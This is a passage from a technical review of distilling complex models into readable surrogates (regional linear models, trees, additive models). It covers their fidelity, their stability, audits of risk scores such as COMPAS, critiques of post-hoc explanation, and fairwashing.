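This comes to 0.85 for one region, 0.96 for two and 0.9994 for sixteen. With a regression model as the teacher, Herbinger and colleagues measured 0.963 with about two regions and 0.9993 with about sixteen, which almost exactly match the calculated values. Two regions already give high fidelity, but with sixteen, a reader has to compare all the linear models to discover one product term. For such data, Herbinger and colleagues suggest considering an additive model with explicit terms for pairs of inputs.

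Curved effects also lead to extra splits when SLIM fits straight lines. In a simulation with curved effects, SLIM needed about 20 regions on average with straight lines, and 61% of its splits were on inputs that had no interactions. When it fitted a flexible curve for each input in each region, it needed about two regions and had an R-squared of 0.93 on test data.

A tree is a poor explanation if a fresh sample from the same source produces different regions. To check this, Herbinger and colleagues repeated each simulation 100 times. When the slope of x₂ took four values and XGBoost was the teacher, SLIM and GUIDE found four regions in every run, except under the strictest stopping rule, which always gave two. With the smooth interaction, SLIM's intermediate stopping rule gave 2 to 14 regions, compared with 9 to 15 for MOB. The researchers also took pairs of trees with the same number of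 regions and counted how often both trees grouped two inputs together or both separated them. By this measure, MOB and CTree were generally more stable with smooth interactions, especially in small trees.

Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) later applied the idea to neural networks in *GLEAMS*. Their variant of MOB keeps splitting until the linear model in each region has an R-squared above 0.95 or too few points remain. They then checked whether the inputs with the largest weights in a region were also the ones that mattered most to the network's predictions there. The rank correlation was 0.77 for a network that rated wines, −0.19 for house sales and 0.01 for the severity of Parkinson's disease, so in the last two cases the weights did not show which inputs mattered within a region. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of inputs in these two data sets and expect that sampling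 more points would help.

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) takes the regions from a network instead of searching for them. The network's hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero when their weighted input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The network is exactly linear across inputs that turn on the same units, so each on-off pattern defines a region. A deep network has far too many of these regions to read, so *REALM* distils it into a network with one wide hidden layer, groups similar on-off patterns, and fits a linear model to each group.

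On California house prices, the deep network had an RMSE of 0.515 and a single sparse linear model had 0.830. REALM, with 150 regions, had 0.608, which closes about 70% of the gap. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, because the regional models learn mainly from true prices.

Using 150 linear models also makes the copy considerably harder to read. With eight inputs and an intercept, the models contain up to 1,350 numbers, slightly more than the 1,281 in Eshbaugh's network for the same data. Cheng and colleagues add a logistic regression to explain why a district belongs to its region, but on this data set it predicted the regions only moderately well. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of a region above a random non-member, was 0.74, while guessing would give 0.5.

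More regions do not always improve accuracy. Each regional model has fewer examples to learn from, and small changes in an input are more likely to move it into another region. On house prices, accuracy improved through 200 regions, though little after 150. On hourly bicycle rentals, it was best at 10 regions and then declined.

### Reading the weights of a logistic regression

Even a single linear model can be hard to read if its output is a probability. In a logistic regression, the same change in the odds can mean a large or a small change in probability, depending on the starting point. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob, whose risks are 0.10 and 0.25. Raising a feature with a weight of 1.61 by one unit multiplies the odds by five, which increases Alice's risk to 0.36 and Bob's to 0.63. If the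 threshold for high risk is 0.5, only Bob crosses it.

The researchers tested whether 36 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan, could make such predictions. They showed the participants the weights of logistic regressions with only two inputs, along with some worked examples, and asked how the output would change when one input changed. The participants usually got the direction right, which requires only the sign of the weight. When asked for the size of the change, they most often answered "don't know", and wrong answers outnumbered right ones.

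Participants did much better with a linearised version of the same models, which replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight ramp that stops at 0 and 1. Dividing each logistic weight by about 5.2 gives the change in probability directly, so a weight of 1.61 becomes an increase of 0.31 for both Alice and Bob. Most answers about the size of the change were correct with this version, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 23 to 50 percentage points. But most participants said neither kind of model was easy to use.

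The participants did not know which kind of model they were looking at, so they could not apply the logistic formula. The study therefore shows that people misjudge logistic weights when they take them at face value. Someone who knows the formula and has a calculator would do better, but few readers of a published list of weights are likely to do that calculation for every case.

Linearising a model changes its predictions only slightly by most measures. Across public data sets on credit and bankruptcy, Dervovic and colleagues found that AUC fell by 0.003 or less on average. The main loss is at the extremes, where any predicted risk below about 7% becomes 0 and any above about 93% becomes 1. On data from the lender Lending Club, this happened to about 80% of the predictions of some of the more flexible additive models.

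## Tree copies of networks that predict intensive-care outcomes

Readers of a decision tree don't have to convert odds to probabilities, because each leaf already holds a probability. *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2015) used trees to copy networks that predicted outcomes for children in intensive care. The best student models appeared to lose no accuracy.

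### Children on ventilators

The data covered 398 children on ventilators, of whom 80 died. The networks had 109 inputs per child, which were named quantities mostly measured once a day rather than the waveforms that bedside monitors record many times a second. One task was to predict death, and the other concerned how many days a child spent off the ventilator.

Che and colleagues trained three kinds of network: a plain feedforward network, an autoencoder (which learns features by reconstructing its inputs) and a recurrent network (which processes the days in sequence). They fitted boosted trees to the networks' soft predictions. Boosting grows trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The students had up to 100 trees with up to 8 leaves each.

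The results for mortality are AUCs, here the chance that a model ranks a random child who died above a random survivor.

| Model | AUC for mortality |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on the outcomes | 0.689 |
| Boosted trees trained on the outcomes | 0.723 |
| Best network | 0.773 |
| Best boosted-tree student | 0.779 |
| Single-tree students | 0.668–0.714 |

On the ventilator task, the AUC fell from 0.772 for the recurrent network to 0.736 for its tree copy. Yet the abstract of *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction*, a later version by Che, Purushotham and Liu, describes the method as interpretable and as strong a predictor as deep learning.

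### Whether the copying lost anything

The mortality results are too noisy to show that nothing was lost. Che and colleagues tested each model on several held-out portions of the data, and the AUCs varied by 0.05 to 0.08 between portions. With 80 deaths and 318 survivors, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.03 for an AUC. Comparing two models on the same children is more precise, but the student's lead over the best network is only 0.006. That is equivalent to correctly ranking about 150 more of the 25,440 possible pairs of a child who died and a child who survived. The loss of 0.036 on the ventilator task could also be partly due to chance.

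The best student, with an AUC of 0.779, was trained to copy a logistic regression that used the autoencoder's features as inputs and had an AUC of 0.746. The student therefore beat its teacher by 0.033. It also scored higher than the best network, which had an AUC of 0.773, but it was not trained to copy that network.

Che and colleagues reported accuracy but not fidelity. The limits that two models' accuracies place on their agreement also apply to AUCs, because each model ranks a pair of one child who died and one who survived either correctly or incorrectly. With AUCs of 0.746 and 0.779, the student and its teacher could have ranked anywhere from 52.5% to 96.7% of these pairs in the same order. The true figure is probably well above the lower limit, since both models were predicting the same deaths, but the published results aren't enough to narrow the range.

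The student's lead of 0.056 over boosted trees trained directly on the outcomes is more convincing. With only 80 deaths to learn from, a student may well learn more from a teacher's probabilities than from the outcomes themselves. A larger study, *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), found a similar advantage using teachers that were large networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Across 16 two-class health data sets, students built with LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, kept 98.8–99.6% of the teacher's AUC on average and did better than LightGBM did without a teacher.

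Those percentages slightly overstate how much performance the students retain, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. If a teacher has an AUC of 0.80, a student that retains 98.8% of it has an AUC of 0.79 and keeps about 97% of the teacher's advantage over guessing. The percentages also measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the teacher.

With enough data, a network may not be needed. *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission* (2024) compared logistic regression, boosted trees and deep learning on 79,657 adult admissions. Boosted trees trained directly on the outcomes had the highest AUC, 0.856 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.867).

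### One tree or many

The best-performing student in the children's study is hard to call interpretable. It has 100 trees with 8 leaves each, which makes 700 yes-or-no tests, and a child's risk is the sum of 100 leaf values. A reader could follow any one tree but would learn little from it, because the other 99 also contribute to the prediction. The single-tree students are far easier to read, but the best had an AUC of 0.714, below that of boosted trees trained without any network and only 0.025 above that of logistic regression.

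The number of trees matters less than the number of inputs each tree combines. If every tree had a single test, the ensemble would be an additive model however many trees it had, because an analyst could sum all the trees that test the same input and plot the total as one curve. Trees with 8 leaves can't be combined this way because each can test up to seven inputs.

Vidal and Ferry describe a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any boosted ensemble can be compiled into a single tree of minimal size with exactly the same outputs, but that tree may be very large. For example, ten trees that each test a single, different yes-or-no input have 20 leaves in total. If every combination of answers gives a different total output, the equivalent single tree needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaves, and the ten small trees are much easier to read.

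*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) predicted how long adults would stay in intensive care, using 21,023 admissions and 217 inputs from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. On test data, a single tree had an R-squared of 0.21 and a sparse linear model had 0.19. Ten rules extracted from a tree ensemble reached 0.31, which is a clear improvement for a model that fits on a page, but they still left over two-thirds of the variation in length of stay unexplained.

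More trees don't guarantee better fidelity. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied a network that chooses how to connect the parts of an electricity grid. A single tree with 100 leaves chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states. A random forest of 100 trees, each trained independently rather than to correct the errors of earlier trees, matched the network in only 63.3%, despite having about 95,000 leaves in total.

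### Clinical studies that measure fidelity

Two clinical studies from 2026 report how closely a small tree matches the model it is meant to explain. *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation* (2026) covers children whose kidney stones were treated with shock waves, which can leave fragments that block the ureter. The teacher was XGBoost, which uses boosted trees rather than a network. A student tree with 13 leaves and a maximum depth of four agreed with the teacher on 84.4% of cases and had an AUC of 0.858 on patients from outside the original data.

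Some of that tree's rules are based on very few children. In the leaf with the highest risk, three of the six children had a blockage, a rate of 50% with an exact 95% confidence interval of 12% to 88%. Several thresholds, such as an age above −0.52, are in standard deviations from the average, so a doctor would have to convert them before using the rules.

*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* (2026) fitted trees to models that estimate how much each patient with a form of heart failure benefits from a drug. Each tree used at most three questions. Across four trials, R-squared was between 0.54 and 0.67, and agreement with the models was between 78% and 82%. The tree for the RELAX trial had the lowest R-squared, 0.540, but matched its model's output more often than the tree for the TOPCAT trial, which had the highest, 0.665.

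The study presents these trees as rules for bedside use. At this level of fidelity, the tree and the full model would disagree on about one patient in five. Nobody can check which answer is right for an individual, because measuring the drug's benefit to a patient would require seeing the outcome both with and without it, and each patient either receives the drug or does not.

### Training the network to suit the tree

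The alternative is to change the teacher. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) introduced tree regularisation, which penalises a network during training if a tree needs many tests to copy it. The quantity that training minimises is

prediction error + λ × average path length

where the average path length is the number of yes-or-no tests that a typical input passes through in the copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

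To compute the penalty, the researchers run a set of inputs through the network, fit a tree to its yes-or-no predictions, and count the tests on each input's path through the tree. Ordinary training can't use this count directly, because it needs a slope to determine which way to adjust each weight, and fitting a tree doesn't provide one. The researchers therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and use the slope of that estimate.

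The trained network still makes the predictions, and the tree is used only to explain them. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) applied the method to recurrent networks on two medical data sets. One had hourly vital signs and laboratory results for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the other had clinic records for 53,236 people with HIV. On the sepsis data, networks whose trees had average path lengths of 20 to 30 had AUCs 0.05 to 0.15 higher than networks trained with standard penalties and copied by trees of similar size.

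A path of 20 to 30 tests is long for a person to follow. *Beyond Sparsity* counts up to 25 tests as few enough to work through by hand, which is possible, but the limit is generous.

Fidelity varied with the outcome. For sepsis, it ranged from 81.4% for death in hospital to 92.6% for one measure of treatment with drugs that raise blood pressure, and for HIV from 84.3% to 93.4%. These rates are hard to judge without knowing how often the network makes each prediction. If a network predicts survival for 90% of patients, a tree that predicts survival for everyone agrees with it 90% of the time.

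A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital, however, gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of death and some young patients with organ failure a low one. The researchers took this as a sign that the data lacked an important variable. But the tree disagreed with its network on almost one prediction in five, so the network may not make these odd predictions. Checking the network's predictions for the patients who reach those branches would show whether it does.

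One small tree may not cover every kind of patient. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) divided patients into groups that doctors already use, such as low, medium and high scores for organ failure, and fitted a separate tree to each. Penalising the total path length made some groups' trees trivial while others stayed complex, so the researchers concentrated the penalty on the most complex groups. On an artificial problem with five regions, the network was 83.0% accurate with no penalty, 84.5% with a single-tree penalty and 93.1% with the regional penalty. The trees needed about 8 tests on average with the regional penalty, compared with 18 with no penalty.

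Across six data sets, the regional trees matched their networks' predictions on 89% of examples on average, with 90.0% for critical care and 89.7% for HIV. Wu and colleagues do not want perfect agreement, because they want the network to handle difficult cases that a small tree would get wrong. But the explanation is then most likely to fail for difficult patients, when a doctor has most reason to want one.

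An HIV specialist compared two trees for a high-risk group, one distilled from the regularised network and the other trained directly on that group's data. The specialist preferred the distilled tree because its tests captured more of the virus's genetics. This result is encouraging but reflects one person's view of one pair of trees. Tree regularisation also can't explain a network that a hospital already uses, since it produces a new network with different behaviour.

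### Whether the same tree comes back

Like model-based trees, ordinary distilled trees can change when an analyst repeats the procedure. If two inputs are almost equally good for the first test, a small change in the data can make the procedure pick the other one, and every test below it may change too.

An analyst with a fixed teacher can reduce the problem by generating more synthetic inputs. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, calculate how many are enough. Let d be the average difference in loss between the best candidate tree and a rival, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one input to the next. A fresh sample of n inputs will prefer the same tree with 95% probability if

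n > 2 × 1.645² × σ² / d²

The factor of 2 arises because both the original sample and the fresh one are random. If d is one-hundredth of σ, the analyst needs about 54,000 inputs, and if d is one-thousandth of σ, about 5.4 million. The records of 398 children would be far too few to settle such a close comparison.

High fidelity does not show that a tree is stable. In a simulation in *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) made 100 tree copies of one random forest, each with different synthetic inputs. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases whether each test could use up to 10,000 inputs or up to a million. They had many different structures under the smaller limit but all had the same structure under the larger one, so the agreement rate alone would have given an analyst no reason to generate more inputs.

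*Approximation Trees* also applied the method to a questionnaire for severe depression, with 836 patients and 88 questions. The resulting tree uses at most five questions per patient and, in 90% of cases, agrees with a random forest that uses all 88. With up to 500,000 synthetic patients per test, the same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs.

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, measure the stability of each test in two parts: how often the algorithm picks the same input, and how much the threshold varies when it does. At each node near the top of the tree, their method repeats the choice about 100 times on fresh synthetic data and keeps the most common result. They prove that the chosen threshold converges to the best one if there is a single best test and the synthetic inputs are spread evenly over their range. For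 an input that ranges from a to b, with n synthetic values, the approximate 95% interval is the chosen threshold plus or minus

3(b − a) / (2(n − 1))

For ages from 0 to 100 and 1,501 values, that is a tenth of a year. The proof first averages out all the other inputs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger when several inputs vary at once.

Lu and Lee tried the method on 481 heart-attack patients, using a forest that predicts survival as the teacher. Both the forest and the tree had a C-index (the counterpart of AUC for survival times) of 0.797, compared with 0.766 for a standard linear survival model. The tree's score includes the effect of large subtrees that the method adds below the stable tests to improve predictions, and these subtrees aren't meant to be read. The stable tests, which are the readable part, accounted for over 90% of the tree's total reduction in error, and the first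 one, whether the patient was in shock, accounted for 84%. On a set of house prices, the readable tests accounted for 74.5% when the teacher was a random forest but only 26.3% when it was a support vector machine, a model with smoother outputs.

Lu and Lee estimate that spreading synthetic examples evenly works well only with fewer than about 20 continuous input variables, and the children's data had 109 input variables. The method also creates many combinations of measurements that no real patient could have, because it ignores how measurements depend on one another.

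These three studies keep the teacher fixed, whereas the tree-regularisation researchers retrained the network from new random weights. On an artificial task with a strong penalty, 7 of 10 runs gave trees with exactly the same structure, and on the sepsis data the trees differed by only a few nodes. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely.

A new sample of patients would also change the teacher network, and Zhou, Xu and Hooker note that only more training data can reduce that source of uncertainty. Only 80 of the 398 children died, so a second group of the same size could easily have produced a different network and a different tree, however many synthetic patients the analyst generated.

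## Copies of risk scores used by police, courts and lenders

Two decision trees are hard to compare if their first tests differ. Two additive models with the same inputs are much easier, because an analyst can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's and do the same for every other input. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, relied on this property to audit four risk scores:

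- COMPAS, which US courts use in bail and parole decisions, rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to reoffend.
- A Chicago Police score, from 0 to 500, rates a person's chance of being involved in a shooting as a victim or an offender.
- The online lender Lending Club rates the risk of its loans.
- A stop-and-frisk formula, proposed by other researchers, rates the chance that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon.

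None of the four risk scores is known to come from a deep network. Experts designed COMPAS from questionnaires, the stop-and-frisk formula has only three weights, and Tan and colleagues had no formula for the other two. The results are still relevant to distilling a network, because training a student requires only the teacher's outputs and the procedure would be the same. As with these scores, an outsider auditing a company's network would be unable to submit new inputs, and the available records might lack some of the inputs the network uses.

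### Two models from the same records

The auditor needs records that give each person's inputs, risk score and actual outcome. One additive model, the student, learns to reproduce the score by least squares. A second, the outcome model, learns to predict the true outcome. For each input x_i, the auditor then computes

difference = (student's curve at x_i) − (outcome model's curve at x_i)

A positive difference means that the score assigns more risk to that value than the outcomes justify. This is the same as comparing a linear student with a direct linear model, except that it compares curves instead of weights.

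Some differences are only noise, so Tan and colleagues trained both models on the same samples, repeated this on many resamples, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference at each value. Each interval covers a single value, not the whole curve, so a few will exclude zero by chance.

Differences between the two models can also come from the scale of the score. The outcome model works in logits, but the relationship between the Chicago score and the outcome was nearly flat below a score of about 350 and steep above it. Without a correction, the models' curves would differ even for inputs that the score weighs correctly. The researchers therefore first passed the Chicago and Lending Club scores through a rising curve that made them linear in the logit of the outcome. The other two scores were already close to linear.

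### Two checks with known answers

The stop-and-frisk formula is

score = 3 × (suspicious object) + 1 × (sight or sound of criminal activity) + 1 × (bulge in clothing)

where each term in brackets is 1 if the officer reported it and 0 otherwise. Tan and colleagues scored 126,457 stops from 2012 with this formula and gave the student 40 inputs. The student recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other inputs zero. This is an easy test, since the teacher is linear and its labels contain no noise. Solving 41 suitable equations would have given the same answer.

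The Chicago data are a harder test, with 16 inputs, of which the police say the score uses eight. The student was given all 16, and its curves were flat for the eight unused inputs, which include race and sex, but not for the others. The unused inputs did help the outcome model predict shootings, so a student that had merely learned patterns in the population would have given them some weight. The student's flat curves therefore reflect the score itself.

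### How closely the students match

Tan and colleagues measured fidelity as the RMSE between the student's output and the actual score. They also trained random forests, which are too complex to read but show how much of a score the available inputs can reproduce.

| Score and range | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs of inputs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
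| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago Police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Stop-and-frisk (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

For Lending Club, replacing straight lines with curves cuts the squared error by 37%, and the forest's error is only 9% lower than the additive student's. An additive model is therefore nearly as faithful as these inputs allow. For Chicago, curves hardly help, but the forest's squared error is 34% lower than the additive student's, so the Chicago score must combine inputs in ways that a separate curve for each input cannot capture.

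Terms for pairs of inputs can be informative even when they add little fidelity. In the Lending Club outcome model, a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than in later years. The student showed a much smaller effect, which may mean the lender was slow to update its score.

For COMPAS, no student model had a root-mean-square error much below 2 points on the 10-point scale. If all ten scores were equally common, an error of 2 points would correspond to an R-squared of about 0.5. If the errors were also normally distributed, the student's prediction would be off by more than 2 points for about one defendant in three.

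### Why COMPAS is hard to copy

A poor match can mean that the student is too simple, the records lack some of the score's inputs, or the scores contain random errors. Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs that uses both models' errors.

Suppose unemployment raises both a defendant's score and the chance of rearrest but is missing from the records. The student's predicted scores and the outcome model's predicted chances of rearrest will then both tend to be too low for unemployed defendants and too high for employed ones. The two models' errors should therefore be positively correlated.

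For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, no interval extended above 0.03. That result is correct for Chicago and stop-and-frisk, whose records contain every input the scores are said to use. The COMPAS correlation is clear but weak, and it is a poor measure of how much is missing. Rearrest is a single yes-or-no event that nobody can predict well, so most of the outcome model's error is unrelated to missing inputs.

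The correlation also doesn't rule out that the student is too simple, because two additive models that leave out the same interaction will have correlated errors. The random forest does rule this out, because it can represent complicated interactions and still matched COMPAS no better than the additive student did. More data did not help much either. Adding 3,000 defendants with scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error from 2.00 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 defendants raised it only to 2.1.

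| Cause of a poor match | Does a forest match better? | Are the two models' errors correlated? |
|---|---|---|
| Student too simple | Yes | Possibly |
| Missing input that predicts the outcome | No | Yes |
| Missing input that does not predict the outcome | No | No |
| Random errors in the scores | No | No |
| *Result for COMPAS* | *No* | *Yes* |

Only a missing input that predicts rearrest fits both results. The table also shows that the test would not detect a score's reliance on something irrelevant to the outcome, because the errors would not be correlated. An auditor would particularly want to know about that.

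COMPAS's documentation supports the finding. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) report in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the score draws on a questionnaire with 137 variables. Tan and colleagues used scores and criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida. Even after adding further county records to these data, Rudin and colleagues could compute only 15 of the 40 items behind the score's main components. They had all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

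### What the curves mean when inputs are missing

The COMPAS student and the outcome model largely agreed on the effect of the number of prior offences. The student assigned more risk to African American defendants, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes justified. It also assigned too much risk to women and too little to men. It gave defendants aged 18 and 19 a low risk, while the outcome model gave them the highest risk of any age. Some of these groups are small, as only 3% of the defendants were aged 18 to 20 and 19% were women.

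Rudin and colleagues object that such curves may bear little relation to COMPAS's real formula, because the recorded inputs act as proxies for the missing ones. Suppose a score adds one point for unemployment and ignores race, and that 60% of one racial group and 30% of another are unemployed. If the records include race but not employment, a student model will score the first group 0.3 points higher on average.

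They tried to isolate the effect of age with a method that works even when some inputs are missing. According to the COMPAS documentation, only a higher age and a later first arrest can lower the score. At any given age, the lowest scores should therefore belong to people with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the effect of age alone. On the scale of the raw score, which COMPAS converts to a 1–10 rating, that edge fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 from then to age 50 and by 0.021 after that, whereas the documentation describes a straight line.

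In this estimate, age adds the most risk for the youngest defendants, whereas Tan and colleagues' student model gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, so at least one of them is wrong about the formula. The lower-edge method could also be wrong, because it assumes that the score is additive and that people with the lowest possible risk on every unrecorded item appear at most ages. The researchers fitted the edge to only 100 people, and nobody outside the company can check the result.

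Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated age effect from the COMPAS score and predicted the remainder. Boosted trees had an RMSE of 0.506 with race as an input and 0.520 without it. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for, and that ProPublica was wrong to infer otherwise from a regression that assumed a linear effect of age.

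Tan and colleagues, however, included race to answer a different question. They point out that a score can be biased without using race, because other inputs contain much of the same information. In the unemployment example, the 0.3-point difference between the average scores of people with similar records is real.

The outcome model offers some protection because it also lacks unemployment as an input. If unemployment raises the risk of rearrest as much as it raises the score, the race curves of both models shift by about the same amount, and the difference between them stays near zero. A remaining difference suggests that the score gives too much or too little weight to something associated with race, but it does not identify what. Tan and colleagues also caution that the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination.

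An auditor can answer some questions without a surrogate. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of the data that auditors need, distinguishes predictions supplied by an organisation from those made by an auditor's surrogate of its model. If the organisation runs its model on complete records and removes some inputs only before sharing the results, fairness measures computed from those predictions are unaffected. A surrogate trained on the reduced records may produce misleading fairness measures.

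### Additive copies of known networks

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted the same kind of student to networks they had trained themselves, with two hidden layers of 512 units. The first two rows of the table give errors, so lower is better, and the last three give AUCs. The final column gives the RMSE between student and network, in logits for the last three rows.

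| Task | Network | Additive student | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (RMSE) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Lending Club's risk score (RMSE) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| Magic telescope data (AUC) | 0.941 | 0.908 | 1.78 |
| Pneumonia (AUC) | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.35 |
| Credit risk (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.15 |

The networks for pneumonia and credit risk were close to additive, and their students predicted the outcomes as well as the networks did. The bicycle network was far from additive. The typical difference between its predictions and its student's was more than twice the network's own error, so the student's curves leave out much of what the network learned.

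Two further experiments tested whether the curves describe the network or just the data. In the first, the researchers trained a pneumonia network on measurements that doctors had grouped into ranges, such as normal and high. The student's inputs were the original measurements, not the ranges, but its curves still had steps at the boundaries of the ranges. In the second, the researchers checked whether a credit network's predictions moved in the direction lending rules would require as each of 16 inputs changed. The student's curves showed one violation, for the number of months since the most recent account was opened. When the researchers varied that input in the network itself, its predictions moved in the wrong direction in 70% of cases.

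More recent results on medical data are similar. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained four kinds of model to predict death or disability after a stroke, and planted errors in copies of them. A nearly additive student with 42 terms had an average R-squared of 0.959 across all 32 models. The average was lowest for the neural networks, at 0.925.

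They also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to audit each model by submitting inputs and studying the predictions. Its surrogates were more faithful, with an average R-squared of 0.976, but they typically had 128 terms, which is a lot to read. GPT-6 Astra found the planted error in 69 of 72 audits. A program written to look for those kinds of error found all the planted errors.

The language model also reported many other problems, and 60% of those the researchers could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described real features of the models that were too small to count. Query access is therefore valuable because it lets an auditor test each claim on the original model before acting on it. Tan and colleagues could query their credit network but not COMPAS.

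### Explaining a score or replacing it

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts and hospitals should not rely on surrogates. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one case in ten, and the person affected can't tell which cases those are. A surrogate that always agreed would make the original unnecessary. The small trees that copied clinical models fell short of 90% agreement, and several disagreed with the originals on nearly one case in five.

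Rudin adds that a surrogate can give the right answer for the wrong reason. A copy of a score based on age and criminal history might predict that score accurately from race, because race is correlated with both. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the same objection to explanations built after a model is trained, arguing that they approximate its outputs but do not show how it reasons. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that some critics go further and consider any match between such an explanation and the model's reasoning a coincidence.

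That last claim is too strong. In the Chicago test, someone choosing eight of the 16 inputs at random would have had a 1 in 12,870 chance of picking the right set.

Rudin's point about individual cases is much harder to answer, because the COMPAS student is typically off by 2 points out of 10 and so cannot explain one defendant's score. It is better suited to questions about averages, such as whether the score puts too much weight on being female. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which fairly describes what Tan and colleagues produced.

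Rudin would prefer courts to use a readable model from the start, and gives an example with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

On the Broward County data, this model is about as accurate as COMPAS. It is also less exposed to clerical errors. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one error, while a form with three has a 3% chance. Rudin notes that COMPAS is probably simple enough to read, but its owner keeps it secret.

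Tan and colleagues' outcome models support Rudin's view that readable models often predict as well as complex ones. The additive model had a higher AUC than the random forest on three of the four data sets, and was no more than 0.02 lower on the fourth. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes a method that learns a readable model directly from data. The model is a table of points that a person can add up by hand, so it needs no surrogate.

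Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, are more favourable to complex models. They argue that an analyst can keep the more accurate complex model and lose little of what a readable one would have shown. On public data sets, complex models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable additive model. Predictions rebuilt using only the complex models' SHAP explanations, which divide each prediction into contributions from the inputs, had an AUC of 0.895.

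But AUC measures accuracy rather than fidelity, which is what Rudin's objection is about. The rebuilt predictions reproduced only about 80% of the variance in the complex models' outputs, so they would still misstate those outputs in many individual cases. They were also slightly less accurate than the additive model, which is its own exact explanation. The study does show that choosing a readable model can reduce accuracy, here by 0.017 in AUC, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on the decision the model is used for.

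Rudin's advice is also for people who build, buy or regulate scores. A defendant or journalist faced with a secret score can't replace it, and a surrogate may be the best evidence available.

### Surrogates that hide unfairness

A company that supplies its own surrogate has a reason to choose one that makes its model look good. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced its title as a term for presenting a surrogate that looks fairer than the model it is supposed to explain.

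A surrogate can agree closely with a model and still make it look fairer than it is. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found surrogates with less than half the measured unfairness of the original model on all four data sets they studied, which covered income, marketing, reoffending and credit. These surrogates agreed with the original on more than 90% of cases for three of the data sets and on more than 81% for reoffending. Fidelity was about as high for people whose records were not used to make the surrogate, so testing it on new people would not necessarily expose the problem.

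High overall agreement is weak evidence that a surrogate preserves differences between groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, and the groups are the same size. A surrogate that makes the same decisions, except that it also approves another tenth of the second group's applicants, agrees with the model on 95% of all applicants but approves both groups at the same rate. In general, if a surrogate disagrees with the model on a fraction δ of all cases and a group makes up a fraction π of the population, the surrogate's approval rate for that group can differ from the model's by as much as δ/π. For a group that makes up 10% of applicants, 95% agreement allows a difference of up to 50 percentage points.

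*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) explains that many surrogates can have similar fidelity but differ in fairness, so even an honest analyst may happen to pick one that looks fairer than the original model. Researchers have proposed reporting the range of fairness among equally faithful surrogates, or comparing fidelity between groups. A large difference in fidelity is a warning sign but not proof, because any imperfect surrogate will fit some groups better than others.

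It is safer to measure fairness on the original model's outputs and use the surrogate only to look for reasons. *Distill-and-Compare* makes this possible because the auditor has the actual scores and fits the surrogate independently of the company. The auditor still depends on whoever supplies the records, and a selective sample could make an unfair score look fair even before the auditor fits a surrogate.

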